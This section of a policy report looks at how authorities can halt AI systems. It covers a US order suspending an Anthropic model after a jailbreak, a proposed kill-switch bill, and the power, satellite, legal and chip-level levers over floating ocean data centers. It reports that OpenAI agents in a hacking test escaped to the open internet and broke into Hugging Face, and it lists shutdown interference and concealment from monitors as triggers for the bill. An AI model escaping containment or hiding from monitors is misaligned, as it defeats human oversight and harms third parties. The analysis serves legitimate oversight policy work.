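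### The dispute and the return

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The letter contained no details of the security concern.

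In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials blamed Anthropic's attitude and accused the company of failing to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the takedown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause the model.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It later gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, also thought the government had overreacted. But even thezvi, who considered the government's case baseless, thought Anthropic should have paused the model while it argued. The company had refused a spoken request and then complied with a written order within hours, so even a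 broadly cooperative operator may not stop a service until it is legally required to.

Access to the models returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to switch it back on.

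### How much the case proves

The withdrawal showed that a government can get a leading model off the market in an afternoon and evening by writing to one company. The letter applied to every destination, so a copy on a node in the Pacific would not have changed Anthropic's decision in practice. Whether a state may act against the node itself at sea is a separate legal question.

This was an easy test, however, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for many people to build their work around it. When Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", it was probably counting everyone who could have used it, since the company disclosed only about 40 million customers in November. Users could also switch to the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, which kept working (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).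 An order covering every Claude model would have tested something much closer to dependence.

It was also not a full model shutdown. The letter reportedly restricted who could have the models but did not require Anthropic to erase them. The weights evidently survived, because the same models returned.

Anthropic may have complied more for political reasons than legal ones. thezvi argues that a literal reading of the export rules would let the company keep answering foreigners' questions from American servers, since the model never leaves the country, and that it might well have won in court. He also thought a lawsuit would have ended any chance of a settlement with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.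 An operator with no business in the United States would have had less reason to comply.

Anthropic also knew exactly what it had to stop, but operators don't always know this. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found a way to communicate with one another and escaped to the open internet. About 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. During those days, nobody could have sent OpenAI a useful order to stop, even if it was willing to obey.

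### The AI Kill Switch Act

Both episodes contributed to the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced on July 23. The sponsors complain in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and their bill would create a power designed for such cases.

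A July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

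The department could issue an emergency order once it determined, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage;
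- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would get neither its own switch nor direct access to the company's servers. The government would check the company's confirmation through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. For a drifting node, operating data would be by far the cheapest of these.

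A company that disagreed with the order would still have to stop the service. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company just large enough for the bill to cover it would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either fine could exceed that income. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system could pay the higher fine every day and still have money left. The bill's other remedy, a lawsuit by the attorney general, is probably the stronger threat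 to such a company because a court could order it to comply.

The emergency power fits neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI episode well, although the sponsors present the bill as an answer to both. In the Fable 5 case, a person tricked the model into doing something its developer had tried to block. Nobody had died, the model had hidden nothing, and it was pursuing the user's goal, so only a generous reading would make that a loss of control. The OpenAI agents did pursue goals of their own, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left the controlled environment, but the model's unreleased status would still be a problem.

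Another objection, described in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), is that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The draft's date suggests otherwise, since OpenAI disclosed the breach eight days later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first point is partly right, because OpenAI took four days to identify its own agents. But that delay is a reason to improve detection, and once a company knows what to stop, a duty to keep the controls ready could only save time.

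The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. His position has improved because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will hold the majority from January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties, but its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

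### A floating platform outside the bill

The bill would cover a company only if it met three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or operate something that incorporates such a system. It must offer that system to others. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

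Suppose the owner of a barge rents its chips to a large AI developer, which runs the model. The department could order the developer to stop, and the developer could carry out every step from land. The department could not give the owner the same order. Somebody might argue that the bill covers the owner because it operates "a system that incorporates" the model, but the owner would still be exempt if it earned too little. This matters mainly if the developer refuses or goes bankrupt, because the owner controls the power supply but would have no duty under the bill to shut it off.

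If a company runs its own platform, the department could have nobody to order. Panthalassa would meet the first two conditions if it sold answers from an expensive model whose developer had published the weights. It would fail the third because it has no commercial node in the water yet, and any other startup would also fail it in its first years.

| Company | Runs a model that took over $100 million of computing | Offers it to others | Earned $500 million from it last year | Could receive an order |
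|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer renting chips on a barge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barge owner that only rents out chips | Probably not | No | No | No |
| New node company selling answers from a downloaded model | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The revenue condition could also exclude new models on land. If "the system" means one particular model, no new model would be covered until the year after it had earned the required revenue. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because it did not exist. The bill would work as its sponsors intend only if "the system" covered a whole product line, such as Claude. Homeland Security could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year and to consider how developers make their weights available. It must also consider the burden on small businesses, which would weigh against including a startup with a few buoys.

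### Stop duties in Europe and elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties to stop AI systems, based on what a system does rather than how much it earns. Perez cites two of these duties. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or runs critical infrastructure, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires a deployer, the organization using the system, to suspend its use when there is reason to think it presents a risk.

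If a hospital used a high-risk diagnostic system that ran on a floating node, Article 26 would require the hospital to stop using it, but the node could keep serving everyone else. The American bill would let the government order the operator to stop the system for all users. The European approach covers small companies that the bill would not cover, but it does less about a general-purpose chatbot, which is not high-risk in most of its uses. A platform owner that only rents out chips would probably fall outside both, since it neither supplies the AI system nor uses it.

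Perez argues that the European rules do not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence would justify it, or when the system may start again. He examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when to restart. South Korea, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of online services, but only at the request of a government agency. In the United States, no AI law yet gives anyone the power to halt a running system, which is why the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

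### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms from AI, and removed those in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. For each one, he recorded whether anything had stopped the system, such as an automatic cutoff, a decision by the company, action by a cloud provider, or an order from a court or agency. If nothing had, he asked whether a stop would have been possible and what was missing.

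Nothing stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, because people could have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. It was mostly technical for vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or on their own.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first round of coding, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. The models agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, these results score 0.46 and 0.32, although Perez notes that the scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category. The finding that most systems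 went unstopped is therefore firmer than the finding about what was missing.

The 80 percent figure mainly shows that people rarely try to stop a harmful system, or rarely can, even when its computers are on land. It does not mean that four out of five orders to stop would fail, because in most of these incidents nobody gave an order. The database also contains only harms that somebody reported publicly, and in some cases, such as a single fake video, the AI had finished its work before anyone noticed.

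Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every site where that is possible, and an emergency power to order whoever runs the underlying infrastructure to stop it. The emergency power would fill the gap that the American bill leaves at sea. An authority could then order the barge's owner to cut power to a tenant's servers, even if the owner had never run an AI model and the tenant had stopped responding.

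## Cutting the data link, the power and the supplies from outside

If an operator refuses an order to stop, or has lost control of its system, an authority can turn to the companies that supply the platform. A moored barge that burns gas needs fuel every few days or weeks, but a free-drifting wave node makes its own electricity and needs almost nothing from land except a satellite connection.

The table shows what would happen if each supplier withdrew. Nobody has tried this on a floating data center, so the times are estimates based on the published designs.

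| Supply | Who provides it | Gas-powered barge at a jetty | Drifting wave node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Telecom companies or a satellite company | Minutes after the last company disconnects it; computers keep running | Minutes after the satellite company disconnects it; computers keep running |
| Power or fuel | Gas supplier or grid company | Minutes for piped gas, days or weeks for stored fuel; then everything stops | No effect |
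| Payment | Banks, card companies, token marketplaces | Weeks or months; computers run until fuel or staff run out | Weeks or months; computers may outlast the company |
| Software updates | Chipmaker and software companies | Months or years; installed software keeps working | The same |
| Spare parts | Chipmaker and equipment makers | Months or years; capacity shrinks slowly | Probably years, unless a vital part fails |
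| Towing | Tug companies | Barge cannot leave; computers keep running | No effect after launch |
| Port access | Port authorities | Barge must leave its berth, if a tug will take it | No effect until the node needs repair |

### Fuel and electricity

The grid company could immediately disconnect a barge like Samsung's in Houston, but data centers normally keep batteries and standby generators for power failures. An authority would also have to stop deliveries of generator fuel.

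A barge that generates its own power can run until its fuel runs out. Suppose a 50 MW barge burns liquefied natural gas and converts half of the fuel's energy into electricity. It would get about 3 megawatt-hours from each cubic meter and use 1,200 megawatt-hours a day, so it would need about 400 cubic meters of fuel a day. A 4,000-cubic-meter tank would last ten days at full power, or 20 if the operator switched off half the chips. The reactors that Samsung and Atomarine hope to use eventually would remove the option of cutting off the fuel supply, since a marine reactor can run for years on one load of fuel.

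The wave node needs no fuel deliveries, so it keeps generating electricity after losing its connection, and its chips can keep computing. They would soon finish the requests they had already received, but a long job stored on board could continue for weeks, and someone could still send a ship to collect the results. Cutting the connection therefore would not shut down the platform, although users couldn't tell the difference.

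### Money, repairs and ports

Freezing a company's money takes longer and acts on the company rather than the machine. An operator that can't collect from its customers or pay its satellite bill will eventually lose service. Panthalassa might lose income sooner, since it plans to sell tokens through spot markets, and a marketplace could drop a seller the same day. But bankruptcy doesn't switch off a node. Panthalassa expects each full-scale node to cost $1 million to $1.5 million to manufacture, not counting logistics and maintenance (Latitude Media, 2026). The company has already spent that money by the time a node is at sea, and the waves that power it are free. A bankrupt company could therefore leave working nodes in the ocean with nobody in charge of them.

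Refusing spare parts would be slower still. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a node with 100 chips would lose one about every two years. But those chips were in a building on land, and a failed pump or a leaking seal could stop a node much sooner. Panthalassa's Sheldon-Coulson expects the coatings to last at least 15 years and the nodes to need only very occasional repairs. Michael Barnard, a climate technology consultant quoted by Latitude Media, calls the design "a stack of hard technologies and harder operations". If he is right, nodes will break down more often than Sheldon-Coulson expects, and a refusal to repair them will matter more.

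Withholding software updates would barely affect either design. It would also leave known security flaws unfixed, which is a problem if the operator has already lost control.

Tugs matter mainly for the barge. If it has no engines, tug companies can keep it at its berth by refusing to move it, and the fuel supplier and the police can still reach it there. A node needs a tug only for its launch. Closing ports to a node already at sea could backfire, because the owner would have nowhere to bring it in.

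### The satellite connection

The data link is the only outside supply that a drifting node needs. Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres* reports that the nodes handle all AI requests through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and that Panthalassa considers this the only link to shore they will ever need. Each node has several satellite transceivers, with a capacity of about one to two gigabits per second. The extra transceivers protect against a broken antenna but not against SpaceX refusing service, because they all use the same network.

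A data center on land can be harder to isolate. It may buy connections from several telecom companies whose cables enter the building by different routes, and an authority must get all of them to disconnect it, because traffic can move to any line that stays open. For a node with a single provider, one order is enough. However, the data center on land has a street address, so the police can go there instead.

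The US Navy experienced this dependence in August 2025, when a global Starlink outage during a test left two dozen uncrewed boats idle off the California coast for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

If SpaceX disconnected a node on purpose, its operator would also lose the ability to command it to shut down or come home. If the operator is willing to help, it should send those commands and confirm that they worked before SpaceX cuts the connection. If an intruder is controlling the node through the link, SpaceX should cut the link immediately, since that shuts out the intruder too. Copies of the model on land would keep running in either case.

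### When Starlink has cut off users

SpaceX has disabled large numbers of terminals before. On October 21, 2025, Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice president, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. Starlink can disable individual terminals by their identification numbers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. A fleet of 250 nodes with four terminals each would have 1,000 terminals, fewer than SpaceX disabled in Myanmar.

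How quickly SpaceX acted is less certain. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* says it was unclear when the devices went offline. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* recounts that Senator Maggie Hassan had urged the company to act in July, three months before the announcement, and that some reports said it had missed terminals in two compounds. In November, US prosecutors were seeking warrants to seize satellite terminals at a scam center, according to the Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*. Finding the right terminals and persuading the company to act took months, although disabling a terminal may take minutes.

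In February 2025, Thailand cut cross-border internet access to five areas with scam centers, which helped push the scammers toward Starlink. By April, the International Justice Mission, a human rights group, counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds, more than twice as many as a year before. People on land can replace a cable with a smuggled satellite dish, but the owner of a drifting node would have to send a ship to install one.

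Brazil's dispute with Starlink in 2024 shows how a government can pressure an unwilling satellite company. In late August, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes froze Starlink's accounts to cover fines owed by the social network X, which Elon Musk also owned. The fines already exceeded $3 million, and de Moraes reasoned that the two companies belonged to the same economic group, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. Days later, he ordered the suspension of X.

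Starlink told Brazil's telecom regulator on September 2 that it would not block X, but a day later it said it was complying, according to Reuters' *Starlink backtracks, complies with order blocking X in Brazil, says regulator* (2024). The Star's *Elon Musk’s Starlink backs down, agrees to block X in Brazil* (2024) puts the company's contracts in Brazil at about 225,000, so it had a lot of business to lose. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that de Moraes unblocked the two companies' accounts after 18.35 million reais was transferred from them to the treasury.

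Brazil asked Starlink to block one website, a smaller demand than disconnecting a paying customer's whole fleet. Its leverage came from Starlink's money and customers in the country. A small state where Starlink has neither would have much less influence, even if a node drifted close to its shore. The United States, where SpaceX is based, would have the most.

The cutoff with the clearest dates took place in Ukraine in February 2026. Russian forces there had thousands of Starlink terminals, according to The Washington Times (2026). Software blocked the service inside Russia, but terminals started working as they approached the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). The Insider reports that by January 31, Ukraine had introduced a rule that blocked signals to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers per hour, to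 stop Russia from using them on drones. On February 5, SpaceX cut off all terminals not registered in Ukraine.

The Russians had a partial substitute within four days. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) reports that they relied mainly on traditional communications at first. On February 9, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister said the Russians had begun mass deliveries of terminals that used the Yamal and Express satellites. They also made more use of a mesh network, in which devices pass data to each other, to navigate drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* reports that units with no backup in their area had lost contact altogether.

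### A second provider or a relay

A node that already carried a terminal for another satellite network could switch over in seconds rather than days. The authority would then need a second order, possibly to a company in a country that did not want to help. The Stimson Center lists French-owned OneWeb, a Eutelsat company, and American-owned Inmarsat among the services already operating in Asia. Amazon and several Chinese companies plan to compete with Starlink. An American order would bind Amazon but probably not a Chinese provider.

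Almost any backup connection would keep a node useful, even one much slower than Starlink. If an Ocean 4 node answered 16 million short requests a day, and each question and its answer together took 5 kilobytes, it would transfer 80 gigabytes a day. That is an average of 7.4 megabits per second, less than 1 percent of the capacity Construction Digital gives for the Starlink link.

Without a second satellite company, the node could still send its data by radio to a nearby ship or another node, which would relay it through its own terminal. Radio signals that carry data fast enough travel in nearly straight lines, so two antennas 5 meters above the water lose contact at about 10 nautical miles. A relay ship would therefore have to stay close, where an aircraft could spot it.

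Relaying data through other nodes would attract less attention. Sheldon-Coulson says Panthalassa filed patents in 2017 on "self-organizing computing grids" of wave-powered machines, so its nodes might someday exchange data with one another. If they did, SpaceX would have to disable every terminal in the fleet, because one working terminal could relay data for nearby nodes.

### Finding and recovering a node

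Disconnecting a node leaves it afloat with its computers running. To shut down the computers or clear a shipping lane, an authority needs a ship and the legal right to board the node or tow it.

It also has to find the node, which can no longer report its position. If the node drifted at one knot in an unknown direction for 42 hours, it could be anywhere in an area of about 5,500 square nautical miles. The area would be smaller if nodes mostly hold their position, as Sheldon-Coulson says they do. Rutgers' *Redwing recovery* describes the search for a much smaller object, an uncrewed ocean glider. Its operators used satellite data and drift forecasts to guide a passing research yacht, which picked it up on May 19, 2026. A node would be visible from farther away, but it would be too heavy for a yacht to lift, since Construction Digital's figures for steel, alloys and ballast add up to about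 1,150 tonnes per node.

A ship traveling at 12 knots would reach a node 500 nautical miles from port in about 42 hours. The crew could then board the node and switch off its chips, although climbing onto the hull would be dangerous in the strong waves that Panthalassa looks for. Towing the node to port would take longer. Full-scale nodes reach 50 to 80 meters below the surface, too deep for most harbors, so the crew would first have to turn the node on its side, as it was when it was towed out. If preparation took 12 hours and the ship towed the node at 4 knots, the whole job, including the ship's trip to the node, would take about a week.

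Ten tugs, each towing one node at a time, would need about six months to bring in a fleet of 250 Ocean 4 nodes, the equivalent of one 50 MW barge. Boarding the nodes to switch them off would be much faster. If they were 20 nautical miles apart and each visit took four hours, ten ships could switch off all 250 in just under eight days, including the trip out. Bad weather could easily double that. The nodes may also be farther from port, because Panthalassa expects its future fleets to operate mainly in the Southern Hemisphere. A ship would need more than five days to reach a node 1,500 nautical miles from port.

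### Disabling the chips remotely

An isolated node would stop computing on its own if its chips needed regular digital licenses from land. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several proposals for such chips. In one, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each need a new license periodically and would block part of the chip's logic when the license expired. In another, an expired license would reduce the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. If licenses lasted a week, SpaceX could stop a node's useful computing within a week just by cutting its connection.

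Nobody makes AI chips like this yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of restrictions built into chips and of hardware-based location tracking as low, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes. It rated the readiness of controls installed at a data center, including kill switches for its chips, as high because there was no technical obstacle to them.

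A node could have a timer that cuts power to the chips unless a signed message arrives every few days. The timer would need only ordinary parts, but the owner would have to install it before launch, and an owner who intended to ignore the authorities would have no reason to install one voluntarily.

Location checks have advanced since that assessment. In the leading method, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which sends back a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. They estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari rates the software version as near-term,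 saying it needs engineering but no basic research. That would probably raise location checks from low to medium on Barnett and colleagues' scale.

However, the method is poorly suited to a node. It can place a chip within about 50 miles, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports a bill to require location checks. That precision requires a nearby server and a fast connection. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds by satellite shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometers, and a disconnected node could not reply at all. SpaceX would know the terminal's position much more precisely, because its satellites have to aim their signals at it.

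Remote disabling has made less progress. Ansari says off-switches built into chips still lack working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Nvidia's current tracking software is optional and, according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA stock*, has no remote shutdown. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the operator can also disable or remove it. The paper also discusses PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that would in principle locate and disable chips using signals sent over the power line. Electrical noise makes the timing unreliable, and a drifting node has no power line to shore.

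Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because whoever controlled the switch would have power over every country that used the chips. Congress is avoiding the issue for now. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. The act would require location checks on exported advanced chips, but it explicitly does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip can operate. Panthalassa's first commercial nodes, due in 2027, will therefore almost certainly carry chips with no off-switch that an outside authority can use.

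## Who may lawfully stop a data center at sea

A coast guard that can reach a node and switch off its chips also needs the legal right to do so. That right depends on where the node is, whether it counts as a ship, and which country registered it. Governments can also act on land, against the people and companies that own, supply or use the node. In the 1960s, European governments tried both boarding offshore radio stations and acting against them on land, and the action on land silenced more stations.

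### How a coastal state's powers shrink with distance

The main rules come from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which divides the sea by distance from a baseline, usually the low-water line along the coast. Rivers and harbors on the landward side are internal waters, where a country has the same authority as on land. American officials with a court order could board Samsung's barge near Houston much as they would enter a warehouse.

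The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from the baseline. The coastal state has sovereignty there, but it must let foreign ships pass through if they do nothing to harm its peace, good order or security. Article 18 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires passage to be continuous and expeditious. A data center that stayed to collect wave energy and answer requests would not meet this requirement, so the coastal state could tow it away.

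The exclusive economic zone runs from the edge of the territorial sea to 200 nautical miles offshore. Foreign ships may sail through it freely, but Article 56 gives the coastal state sovereign rights over producing energy from the water, currents and winds. Article 60 gives it exclusive jurisdiction over installations for economic purposes and the right to authorize and regulate them. Aikido's turbine off the United Kingdom would need British permission under both articles, and Britain could make a working off-switch a condition of the license.

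A wave-powered node drifting through the zone is a harder case. Its owner could argue that it is a ship exercising freedom of navigation, and that waves push it along as wind pushes a sailboat. The coastal state could reply that the node is also generating electricity for a business, which article 56 reserves to that state. That argument seems stronger while the chips are running. The coastal state's power to board the node is less clear. Article 73 expressly allows boarding and arrest to protect fish and other living resources, but the convention has no matching article for energy. If the node counts as an installation, this problem does not arise, because the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over it.

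The high seas begin 200 nautical miles from the coast, and no country may claim them. Under article 92 of the United Nations' *Part VII High Seas*, a ship there is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. Panthalassa's nodes would mostly fall under this rule, since the company designs them to work hundreds of miles from any coast, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026).

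The United States has never joined the 1982 convention, but it accepts most of the navigation rules as customary law, which binds countries without a treaty. It also joined the 1958 High Seas Convention, which has the same rule on flag states. An American coast guard crew therefore works under much the same limits as a French or Japanese one.

### When a warship may board

Article 110 allows a warship to board a foreign ship on the high seas if there is reasonable ground to suspect one of the following:

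- piracy;
- slave trading;
- unauthorized broadcasting, if the warship's country has jurisdiction over it;
- that the ship has no nationality;
- that the ship really has the warship's own nationality, although it flies another flag or refuses to show one.

None of the listed grounds for stopping a vessel covers running a dangerous AI model, even if read broadly. Piracy means violence, detention or plunder by the crew or passengers of a private ship, and a node has neither. Unauthorized broadcasting means radio or television for the general public, but a node sends each answer to one user. Only a node that streamed programs to anyone with a receiver might qualify.

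Lack of nationality is the legal ground most likely to matter. On December 10, 2025, US forces seized the oil tanker *Skipper* under a warrant from a federal judge. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* reports that the ship appeared to be registered in Guyana, but Guyana denied it, which left the ship stateless. Four weeks later, the US Coast Guard seized another tanker, the *Bella 1*, off the United Kingdom after a chase that began in the Caribbean. CNA's *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026) reports that during the chase the tanker switched from claiming Guyana's flag, almost certainly falsely, to Russian registration.

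Russia said it had given the ship temporary permission to fly its flag, while the United States considered the ship stateless. According to Just Security, the dispute depends partly on whether the change of flag was valid. Under article 92, a ship may not change its flag during a voyage except in a real transfer of ownership or change of registry, and a ship that uses two flags for convenience may count as stateless. An owner who switched a node's registration to escape an order could end up with less protection than before.

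Other countries may be more cautious than the United States about boarding. *U.S. Law Enforcement Admiralty Jurisdiction Over Seasteads* (Balloun, 2015) warns people planning floating settlements that the United States exercises broad power over the high seas. But article 110 entitles a boarded ship to compensation for any loss if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it.

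A country can avoid that risk by asking the flag state for permission to board. If the flag state refuses, the country can report that the flag state isn't controlling its ship properly, and the flag state must investigate. The convention does not let the complaining country take over if the investigation produces no result.

A coastal state can also chase a ship out of its waters onto the high seas if the ship broke the state's laws there. The chase must start inside the relevant zone and continue without a break. The pursuers must first give a signal to stop that can be seen or heard from the ship, but an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to notice it.

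### Ship, installation or neither

The convention does not define "ship", and no court has decided whether a computing node is one. The best argument for calling it a ship is that it moves and steers itself. American courts have given mobility a lot of weight, as the decisions collected in Comité Maritime International's *NMLA response to the 1st CMI MORU IWG Questionnaire* (2024) show. One court held that a drilling craft was a vessel because it had worked at 19 sites in two years. Another said that semisubmersible drilling rigs are generally vessels.

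However, a node carries nothing to a destination. In 2013, the US Supreme Court held that a floating home was not a vessel because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or goods over water. That home had no engine or steering, whereas Panthalassa's node can travel to its working area and return. An American court would probably call the node a vessel, but a court elsewhere could disagree.

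A floating data center can also reasonably be called an installation, since it stays in one region and generates electricity. Article 87 gives all states the freedom to build installations on the high seas. *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* (International Law Blog, 2023) notes that they must have due regard for other states and must not build on a coastal state's extended continental shelf, which a floating structure does not touch.

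But the freedom belongs to states, so a company can claim it only through a state. A ship does this through its flag. Robertson (1982), in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, found no equivalent for platforms fixed to the seabed, which left it unclear which country had jurisdiction over them. He cites a suggestion that the owner's nationality would be enough. Hutchins (2021), in *Crafting an International Legal Framework for Renewable Energy on the High Seas*, asks whether existing law can manage wave and wind devices there.

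A node could also be a large piece of drifting equipment rather than a ship or an installation. The Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating settlements, says that in international waters a floating home without a flag has the same status as debris or, worse, a suspicious vessel that any patrol may seize. It bases this on a 2019 case in which the Thai navy removed a small floating home near Phuket that its occupants said was outside Thai waters.

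| Legal status | In a country's economic zone | On the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| Ship with a flag | May sail through; the coastal state can object to power generation | Only the flag state may act, with narrow exceptions |
| Ship without a flag | The coastal state has the same powers, and any warship may board to check nationality | Any warship may board to check nationality |
| Installation | The coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction | Unsettled; probably the owner's country |
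| Neither | Unsettled; the coastal state is the likeliest to act | Unsettled; probably the owner's country |

A careful owner would therefore register a node as a ship. Registration would keep most navies away but give one government full authority over the node. It would also help with the satellite connection. Robertson cites an international rule that a private radio transmitter needs a license from the government it is subject to, and an unregistered node might have no government to issue one.

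Registration creates its own problem, because article 94 requires the flag state to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of each ship. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships to deal with such problems. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and to bring a binding one into force in 2032. The drafts keep a human master responsible for every ship but allow that person to work on land, so a node under these rules would have a named person whom the police could visit. But the code is for cargo ships and would not decide whether a computing buoy is a ship.

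### Jurisdiction over people and companies on land

A country can often make rules about activity at sea that it is not allowed to enforce there. As Robertson explains, it may regulate what its own citizens and companies do anywhere. It may also, within limits, regulate conduct abroad that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects at home. It must normally enforce those rules on its own territory or its own ships. France could outlaw a fraud service that operated from a Pacific node and targeted French victims, but it would have to make arrests in France rather than send a warship to the node.

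This restriction matters little when the business has people, money or suppliers in the country. The owner's government can order executives to send a shutdown command and prosecute those who refuse. The chip supplier's government can forbid sales and repairs. SpaceX answers to the United States and, as Brazil showed, to other countries where it has customers and money. Governments can also forbid people on their territory from buying from the node and insurers from covering it.

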